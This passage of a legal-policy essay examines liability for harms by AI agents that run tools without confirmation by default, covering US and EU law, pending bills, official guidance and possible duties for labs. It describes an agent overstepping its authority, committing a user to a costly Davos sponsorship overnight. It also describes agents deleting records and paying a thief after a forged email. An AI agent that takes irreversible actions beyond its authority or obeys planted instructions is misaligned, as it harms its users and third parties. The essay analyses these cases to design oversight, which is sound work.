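New York has a rule that fits defaults more closely. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), the state's highest court considered a school bus sold without an optional reversing alarm. It held that a product isn't defective for lacking an optional safety feature if the buyer knows the product well and is actually aware of the feature, in some normal uses the product isn't unreasonably dangerous without it, and the buyer can weigh the risks of doing without it. A developer who read about the confirmation setting and declined it resembles the buyer in that case. The platform's defence would be weaker if the developer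 never learned that the setting existed. No court appears to have applied the rule to an agent kit.

### Deleted records: a worked example

Suppose a small firm sells an agent that cleans customer databases. The firm built it with a platform's SDK that runs tools without confirmation by default, and never changed the setting. A wholesaler asks the agent to merge duplicate contacts. The agent deletes 4,000 records, and the wholesaler has no backup.

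The wholesaler's simplest claim is against the firm, for breach of contract. The wholesaler must show that the agent fell short of what the contract promised, or that the firm failed to use the care the law implies in the contract, and that this caused a measurable loss. The firm can't excuse itself by blaming the SDK, because it chose the SDK and wrote or selected the tool that deletes records. Its contract may give it a better defense, since business software terms often cap damages, exclude lost data or make the customer responsible for backups. Courts refuse to enforce some of these clauses, particularly in cases of gross negligence, but they usually give businesses more freedom to limit their liability to each other than to consumers.

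The claim against the platform is harder because the wholesaler probably has no contract with it. In a US negligence case, the wholesaler would have to show that the platform owed it a duty of care and was careless. Many states also bar negligence and product liability claims for purely financial loss, and courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

Even without that bar, the wholesaler would need to show that the SDK was defective. The platform would answer that the SDK worked as documented and couldn't distinguish a function that deletes records from one that checks the weather. That answer is much weaker if the platform itself wrote the deletion tool. A claimant could cite Microsoft's harness, which requires approval for its own file tools, as evidence that a safer design was practical.

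The wholesaler must also prove that a stricter default would have prevented the loss. The firm would have had to leave confirmation on, and somebody would have had to read the request and refuse it. Suppose there was a 70% chance of the first and, if it happened, a 60% chance of the second. Both numbers are invented, but together they give:

0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

A 42% probability of causation does not meet the usual civil standard in the United States, which requires a claimant to show that something is more likely than not. A default could therefore prevent two in five such accidents, yet no victim could prove causation from these averages alone. Evidence about the particular case could change the result, for instance by showing that the firm had kept every other safeguard on and that the wholesaler's staff had refused similar requests before.

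Suppose the customer is a private person in the EU, the data is a family history archive, and the product reached the market after 9 December 2026.

| | Against the firm that sells the agent | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer must show | The agent was defective and caused the loss | The SDK was defective, made the agent defective and caused the loss |
| Need to prove carelessness | No | No |
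| Likely defence | The agent was as safe as people could expect | The fault lay in the agent's design, not in the SDK |
| Effect of contract terms on the claim | They can't exclude or limit liability | They can't exclude or limit liability |

The directive makes it easier for this customer to prove a claim. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the firm or the platform to disclose relevant documents, and it presumes a defect if the defendant doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but the product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. It also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the customer suffered. From December 2027, a company that ships an insecure default in breach of the CRA could therefore face liability claims as well as fines.

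The customer must still have suffered a loss. If a backup can restore the archive at no cost, the deletion alone doesn't normally entitle the customer to compensation.

If both companies are liable, the customer can recover the full amount from either. Their contract then helps determine how they divide it. A platform's standard terms may limit what the smaller firm can reclaim, so that firm could bear most of the cost even though the platform chose the default. In the reverse case, where a small company supplied the defective software, the directive lets the manufacturer agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from it.

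### Bills and drafts in the United States

As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the following proposals.

| Proposal | Stage | Who could be liable |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, 2025 | Developers of AI systems, for careless design, poor warnings, broken warranties or dangerous defects |
| Hawley–Murphy agent bill | Senate bill, autumn 2026 | Operators and developers of agents, for hacking |
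| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | AI developers, even if they took reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Developers, for unintended actions by their models against third parties |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing law covers agents well. The main federal hacking law requires intent, and it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would be to blame. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

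The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would matter most for defaults. Someone claiming that a design was defective would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a kit with confirmation turned on could serve as that alternative. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the wholesaler could sue. It would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit an AI developer's liability to the business deploying its system.

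Under the bill, the developer of an AI system is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a customer's "substantial modification". Such a modification must be a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the product's purpose, function, design or use. A firm that keeps a default has made no change, and even turning a safeguard off would rarely qualify if the platform documents that option. The bill would therefore give a platform little protection for permissive settings, provided a court treats the SDK as part of the AI system. But the firm that codes the agent is probably also a developer under the bill, so a claimant could sue both.

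A discussion draft from Senator Blackburn has similar terms. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it would treat customers who substantially modify a system as its developers and make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, goes further by making human control mechanisms a factor in whether a model is defective. It would treat the lab as the manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

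The two agent proposals from this autumn address different harms. The Hawley–Murphy bill would impose criminal and civil liability for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). It probably wouldn't cover an agent that deletes records in a database it has permission to edit. Under the CLAIM Act, a proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, third parties would face fewer obstacles in bringing claims against the companies that develop AI (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Because reasonable care would be no defence, a lab couldn't escape liability by showing that other labs ship the same default.

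Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call its liability regime ambitious. The Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A lab might then be liable for a harmful deletion whether the confirmation setting was on or off, which would give it its own reason to choose stricter defaults.

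In the deleted-records example, much would depend on who counts as a third party. A stranger whose website the agent damages clearly would, but a court might see the wholesaler as a user because it chose to use the agent. It is also unclear what counts as "unintended" when a customer gives a vague instruction and the agent carries it out too broadly.

The draft would also let the government require "meaningful human oversight", but Hashim and colleagues describe this as a limit on automated AI research, not as a rule that agents must ask before they act. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

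### Official advice on agents

Government guidance is more specific about agents than any of these laws, but companies can generally ignore it unless a contract or regulator requires them to follow it.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners published their main advice on defaults in 2023, before most current agents existed. They urge software manufacturers to ship secure settings at no extra charge and to replace "hardening guides", which tell customers how to make a product safer, with "loosening guides", which explain the risk of relaxing each setting. They also recommend including audit logs at no extra charge. For an agent kit, this would mean requiring confirmation or tightly limiting tools by default, with a clear warning beside the switch that removes these safeguards.

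The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began more specific work in August 2025, when it proposed security controls for single agents and groups of agents, based on its existing catalogue for federal systems. In January 2026 its AI centre asked the public how to secure agents, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. None of these steps required private companies to adopt a particular default.

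Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched by the country's media and technology regulator in January 2026, comes closest to addressing the settings in an agent kit. It advises organisations to limit each agent's tools and permissions, and to require human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns that reviewers may come to trust agents too much, and recommends checking whether their oversight works. The framework is voluntary and mainly addresses the organisations that deploy agents, not the platforms that supply the kits.

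A claimant in a negligence case can still use advice as evidence of what a careful company would have done, though a court doesn't have to agree. The wholesaler could cite Singapore's advice on irreversible actions in its claim against the firm, and CISA's advice on secure defaults in its claim against the platform.

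## Should labs bear an extra duty for the defaults they ship

Suppose a small firm sells an agent that pays suppliers' invoices for building companies. The firm builds it with a lab's SDK, writes its own `send_payment` tool and leaves the approval field blank, so the tool runs without approval whenever the model calls it. A thief sends the agent a forged email saying that a timber merchant has changed banks, and the agent pays the thief $8,000. The lab chose the default that let the tool run without approval, although it didn't sell or run the agent or know that it existed.

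Few people dispute that a lab has some responsibility for its model and for the products it sells under its own name. They disagree about whether it has an extra duty for the foreseeable effects of its defaults in products that other companies run. A default's effects include only what would have happened differently without it, so the default didn't cause this loss if the firm would have turned confirmation off anyway or its customer would have approved the payment. A duty can also be much lighter than liability, since a lab could be required to give developers a clear warning without owing the building company $8,000.

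The lab could have predicted that some developers would leave the field blank on a tool that moves money, even if it couldn't have predicted this particular theft. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, an article on liability for agents, takes seriously the idea that harms can be foreseeable as a class. But Yao argues that this kind of foreseeability only helps to establish that somebody had a duty of care, and doesn't settle how to divide the fault among several parties.

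The labs' safety frameworks mostly cover the safeguards a lab promises once a model reaches a given level of capability, not the defaults it ships. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that this approach "makes the model secure, not the system safe". A model could pass every test in such a framework and still send money to a thief because nothing in a firm's software made it wait.

### How companies divide responsibility now

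*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Each party can blame the others, because the model's developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that deployed the agent could have required approval, the user could have kept control of purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a human buyer's consent. The researchers want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and they want society to agree on what each party should do to prevent such harms.

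The white paper also acknowledges that a lab can be more than a model supplier. If a company builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's hosted interface, both the company and OpenAI are deployers, because OpenAI runs the model and connects it to tools. But the paper does not address how two deployers should split their responsibilities, which is the question that defaults raise.

Contracts are more definite about who is responsible. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared the terms and documentation of coding agents across 121 archived documents. In GitHub's AI terms for business customers, a clause headed "Shared Responsibility" makes GitHub answerable for its own commitments in the document and the customer "solely responsible for any application or agent" it creates. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, requires users who turn on automatic code execution to accept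 all the risks, including data loss, and to provide their own safeguards. Holding users responsible is easier to justify when they have to turn the mode on, as Cursor's do. The case is weaker for a developer who leaves an SDK's approval field blank, because that developer may never have made a choice.

Another clause in Cursor's terms makes users responsible for evaluating every suggestion they use. Yet Cursor also sells a feature that automatically approves code changes below a risk threshold the user sets. Farrag and Saber point out that the approval looks the same in the record whether a person or the software made the judgement. In the documents they collected, they found no record that would show whether a user had done the checking the terms require.

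Such contracts are poor evidence of who ought to bear a duty, because one side usually writes them. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that suppliers of AI services use their terms to keep control over the technology while disclaiming responsibility for what results from its use. The typical customer gets a take-it-or-leave-it contract and has no access to the supplier's systems.

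Engineers pass responsibility along too. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged possible harms but thought someone else should deal with them. One engineer assembled translation demos from ready-made components and didn't think it was his job to correct bias in them, because "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". He expected any engineer who used his work to know about the problem.

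The interviews don't show how common this attitude is, because they predate current agents and the researchers found some participants through their own contacts. But they suggest that a safeguard can go missing when the person writing a quickstart expects developers to add an approval step before they ship, while developers expect the platform's code to be suitable as it stands. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment.

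### Why a lab might owe more

The simplest argument for an extra duty is that a lab, by changing one value in its SDK, can protect every product that leaves that field blank. No downstream firm can do this. But a mistake in a default spreads just as widely, as did the SDK flaws that He and colleagues catalogued. A badly designed confirmation step, for example, could stop thousands of firms' payments on the same night. That risk is a good reason to test a stricter default and introduce it gradually, but not to prefer a permissive one, which would reach just as many products.

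A lab may also see patterns that its customers can't. If fifty firms each report one unwanted payment, each firm may think it was unlucky, but the lab can recognise a common cause. But each firm knows what its tool does, who is watching it and whether the bank can reverse a payment. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company can't see, often only one or two steps away. They conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both the technology and its use to assess the risks reliably.

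*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why companies don't always warn each other about risks: suppliers keep information about risks confidential, they may not realise they have created one, and some risks appear only when several companies' parts are combined. The payment agent is an example of the third, because it combines a default that runs tools without approval with a tool that makes payments. The default is harmless if the tool only checks the weather, and a payment tool is much safer if somebody reviews each payment.

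The argument that labs bear an extra duty because of what they know is strongest for hosted services, where the lab may hold the transcript of every run. A lab that collects its customers' traces by default also has less excuse for missing a pattern in them.

Cost is a third consideration. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some safeguards work more reliably in the model than in each product built on it. Its examples are preventing an agent from reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content. Almost every product needs those protections, whereas the value of a confirmation step varies greatly from one tool to another. A prompt is worth its cost when:

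*p* × *c* × *L* > *t*

Here *p* is the probability that a call is harmful, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful call, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *t* is the cost of the reviewer's time. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Payment | Shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls (*p*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that the reviewer catches one (*c*) | 50% | 50% |
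| Loss from each (*L*) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected saving per prompt | $1.00 | $0.01 |
| Cost of 20 seconds at $40 an hour (*t*) | $0.22 | $0.22 |

With these numbers, asking before each payment saves more than four times what it costs, while asking before each shell command costs 22 times what it saves. So the case for prevention by the lab is good for a narrow group of tools but poor for one setting that covers every tool.

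Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, proposes allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. In the payment case, the lab and the firm could each have prevented the loss with about one line of code. The lab has more money and more engineers, but the firm knew that the tool sent payments. Kolt's test supports giving both a duty, though not necessarily the same one.

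The last argument is that a default works as advice, as the research on consumers suggests. A lab probably knows more than its customers about how often its model makes mistakes, so developers have some reason to follow its settings. A lab can answer that its documentation recommends something stricter, as Microsoft's sample code does, but developers who don't read that advice still get the default. If a lab thinks payments need approval, it is odd to ship software that doesn't require it by default.

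*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places responsibility downstream of the lab. It describes the agent as the software wrapped around the model, and argues that because this software receives the model's recommendations, it is responsible for accepting them and activating the tools. This fits a firm that writes its own wrapper. But when a firm uses a lab's SDK, the lab supplies much of the wrapper, including the code that accepts a tool call when the approval field is blank. By the paper's own reasoning, the lab is responsible for that step.

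### What a stricter duty could break

A lab that feared blame might make its SDK ask for approval before every action. People who see too many requests may stop reading them, and developers may turn the feature off. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that users who must approve many decisions have less time to consider each one. In the formula above, unnecessary prompts can therefore lower *c* for the necessary ones, so an SDK that asks before each file read could make its payment prompt less effective. A duty to protect users would therefore have to include a duty not to ask when the risk is small.

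Labs might also respond to an extra duty by offering less. If they were responsible only for the defaults in their kits, they could withdraw the kits and sell a bare interface that returns the model's request and leaves everything else to the customer. Many customers would then write their own loops with no confirmation step. Kolt discusses a similar problem in agency law, where a person's liability for an agent depends on how much control they have over the agent. If that rule applied to AI, operators could reduce their liability by giving up control.

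Labs have commercial reasons to keep offering their kits, which help customers build products that use the labs' paid models. They would probably keep offering them under a light duty, but might withdraw them if liability were unlimited. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to withdraw by applying some duties to any company that sells model access for tool use, however it packages that access, and by limiting the liability of labs that ship tested safeguards. Volunteers who maintain open-source frameworks would need more lenient rules, because they have no revenue to offset the risk.

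Another objection is that developers can remove any safeguard from open-source code. As one open-source contributor told Widder and Nafus, "you can't control that". A lab shouldn't have to answer for a firm that deletes the approval check, but it can answer for the version it released, since a default matters mainly to developers who leave the code alone.

It can be hard to warn the users of freely available code. One interviewee worked for a company that offered its software both as open source and as a download that required an email address. He preferred the email-gated download because it let the company contact its users. Labs have another way to reach users, because software that calls their models normally uses a customer's API key, even if the customer got the SDK from a public site.

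The objection about power is harder to answer. Cobbe and colleagues note that a large supplier depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the supplier for a critical part of its product. A lab with a duty to decide which actions need approval could favour its own products, for instance by requiring approval for payments through a competitor's service but not through its own. Apple worded the prompt for its own advertising more positively than the one for other companies' apps, which shows that the concern is realistic.

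Labs already have this power, however, and a permissive default is also a decision on behalf of other companies' users. It would help to require labs to apply the same rule to their own tools and competitors' tools, publish the reason for it, and let developers override it. Even under these conditions, a few labs could settle on one list of risky actions that became the norm for everyone. An independent standards body could maintain the list instead, though it would probably update it more slowly.

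Finally, firms that build agents may take less care if they expect the lab to answer for mistakes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without reducing the responsibility of the regulated business that uses the AI. The lab's duty therefore doesn't have to replace anyone else's, but a firm that expects the lab to cover half of each loss still has less reason to prevent it.

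At present, blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over it. Farrag and Saber use Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone". A default that asks people to confirm the system's actions can make the problem worse. If a clerk approves forty payments in a row and the last one is fraudulent, the lab and the firm can both blame the clerk for approving it. Extra prompts may protect the companies more than the user, unless they give the user enough information to spot the fraud.

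### Five duties and one payment agent

The table lists possible duties from lightest to heaviest, with the effect each could have had on the $8,000 payment.

| Duty | What the lab would do | Effect on the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Publish defaults and announce changes | List every safeguard's default value and give notice before changing it | Helps if the firm reads the list |
| Make examples match the advice | Show approval turned on in any example that moves money | Helps if the firm copied the example |
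| Test defaults and publish override rates | Measure how many developers turn each safeguard off, and report it | None at first; could improve later defaults |
| Protect irreversible actions | Require approval for them unless the developer opts out | Pauses the payment, though a person may still approve it |
| Accept liability | Cover part or all of the loss | Compensates the customer afterwards |

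#### Publishing defaults

Even careful readers find it hard to learn what a product does by default. Farrag and Saber identified 15 mechanisms that require a check of an agent's work before it proceeds. The vendors stated the default for six, and the researchers had to infer the other nine. The researchers also made eight claims that something was missing from the documentation, but other readers checked these claims and refuted five. A dated list of defaults for each version would spare developers and auditors much of this work and take a lab very little effort.

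Notice of a changed default matters most to firms that never set the value themselves. If the lab loosened a default, an agent that used to wait for approval could start sending payments without it, even though the firm hadn't changed its code. A lab could prevent this by loosening a default only in a new version, so that developers keep the old value until they upgrade. Stricter defaults need notice too, or a payroll run could stall because nobody knew it now required approval. AWS announced its stricter S3 default almost four months in advance.

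None of the objections above applies strongly to this duty. But the duty is weak, because the firm in the example could have found the default in the documentation and never looked.

#### Matching the examples

Labs fully control their own documentation, so they can't say they didn't know the customer's product or blame later changes to the code. A workable rule would require any example that pays, deletes, sends messages or reads private data to turn approval on and pass the request to a person. Quickstarts that only read public data could stay as they are. The lab would write a few more lines, and its demonstration would take two steps instead of one.

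This helps the payment firm only if the firm started from the lab's example. The lab can't correct code that developers have already copied, or tutorials on other companies' sites. The duty is still easy to justify, because the only benefit developers get from an example that contradicts the lab's own recommendation is a quicker demonstration.

#### Testing and override rates

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented relatively little about the relationships between organisations in AI supply chains. Labs could fill part of that gap by reporting how many customers override each safeguard. On a hosted service, the lab already has the settings. With an SDK, it would need reports from the customer's software, and some customers would refuse, with good reason, to send them.

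The figures would have to be separate for each kind of tool. Suppose 5% of agents have a payment tool and 90% of their developers keep confirmation on, but only 30% of other developers do. The overall share that keeps it is:

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33

A lab that published only the total would report that two thirds of developers reject the safeguard. It might then remove the safeguard, even though nearly everyone whose agent handles money wants it. (These numbers are also invented.) The lab should also, as far as it can, separate developers who chose a setting from those who copied it in with quickstart code.

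The most informative way to test a default's effect would be to give some developers a permissive one at random, but a lab shouldn't do that with real payments if it expects some to go wrong. It could instead use pretend money, or compare two protective designs, such as a confirmation prompt for every payment and one only for new payees.

This duty is worth imposing on large hosted services, even though it wouldn't have saved the $8,000, because only the labs can collect at scale the facts needed to choose a stricter default. A lab could publish percentages without revealing how many customers it has.

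#### Protecting irreversible actions

Shavit and colleagues wrote that large, irreversible financial transactions may be too important to leave to an agent. They also suggested that models should assume by default that users would rather not spend money. But this default is part of the model's behaviour, so it is less dependable than an approval setting in the software.

An SDK can't detect which of a firm's functions send payments, so a better design is to have no default for whether a tool's action can be undone. The SDK could refuse to load a tool until the developer answers that question, and then require approval for any action that can't be undone. The firm would supply the knowledge the lab lacks. Some developers would answer falsely to avoid the prompts, but the lab would have made sure that none overlooked the question. The lab can require approval from the start for payment tools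 it writes itself, because it already knows the answer for those.

A pause may still not stop the theft. The building company owes the timber merchant $8,000, so a clerk who sees only a name and an amount will probably approve the payment. The prompt has to show that the bank account is different from last time, which only the firm's software can detect. A spending cap would help even if nobody reads the prompt. With a limit of $2,000 a day, the thief would get at most a quarter of the money on the first day, and splitting the payment wouldn't get around the limit.

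A payment setting can miss an agent's agreement to pay, as a real case shows. Yao recounts a *New York Times* report from March 2026 about a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The man said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

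In this account, the harm came from a promise, and an agent needs only a messaging tool to make one. A default that guarded only payment tools wouldn't have prevented it. Yao wants agents to ask before any high-risk action, including actions that affect third parties or have legal consequences. He observes that current coding agents mainly guard technical steps such as commands and network requests. A lab can't meet Yao's standard with a setting for each tool, because whether an email commits the user to anything depends on its wording. A lab could reasonably be required to protect payment tools by default, while the firm would remain responsible for limiting what its agent may agree to.

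#### Accepting liability

Under Yao's approach, the developer, the tool provider or the deployer may be liable if an agent could make such commitments without spending caps, limited authority or confirmation. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to pay may share the fault. The approach doesn't settle how to divide the loss between a lab that shipped a permissive default and a firm that kept it.

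In Yao's treatment of autonomous modes, a user's decision to relax control counts against that user if it was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. The same reasoning suggests that a firm that turned approval off after a clear warning should bear more of the loss than a firm that left the field blank. Applying this rule would require knowing which of the two the firm did, and Anthropic's session records, for example, don't show that. If important records are missing, Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whichever party controlled the logging. That would give labs a reason to record whether a value came from the developer or the default.

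A lab could accept liability for the whole loss or only for the default's share of it. With the invented figures from the deleted-records example, a protective default would have had a 42% chance of preventing the loss, so the lab's share would be:

0.42 × $8,000 = $3,360

This matches what the lab pays to the harm its choice is expected to cause, and a victim would not be left with nothing because 42% is less than half. But no court or insurer could use this calculation without real override and refusal rates. Full liability needs fewer numbers, but it would make the lab pay even when the clerk would have approved the payment anyway. The lab would probably respond by banning payment tools or charging every customer for the risk, and the firm would have less reason to check for changed bank details.

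Proportionate liability is reasonable when a lab runs the agent service and wrote the payment tool, because the lab knows what the tool does and can record who chose the setting. It is premature when a customer wrote the function and connected it to an SDK on the customer's own machines. In that case, the lab should first have to make the customer state whether the action can be undone, and a customer that answers falsely should bear the loss itself.
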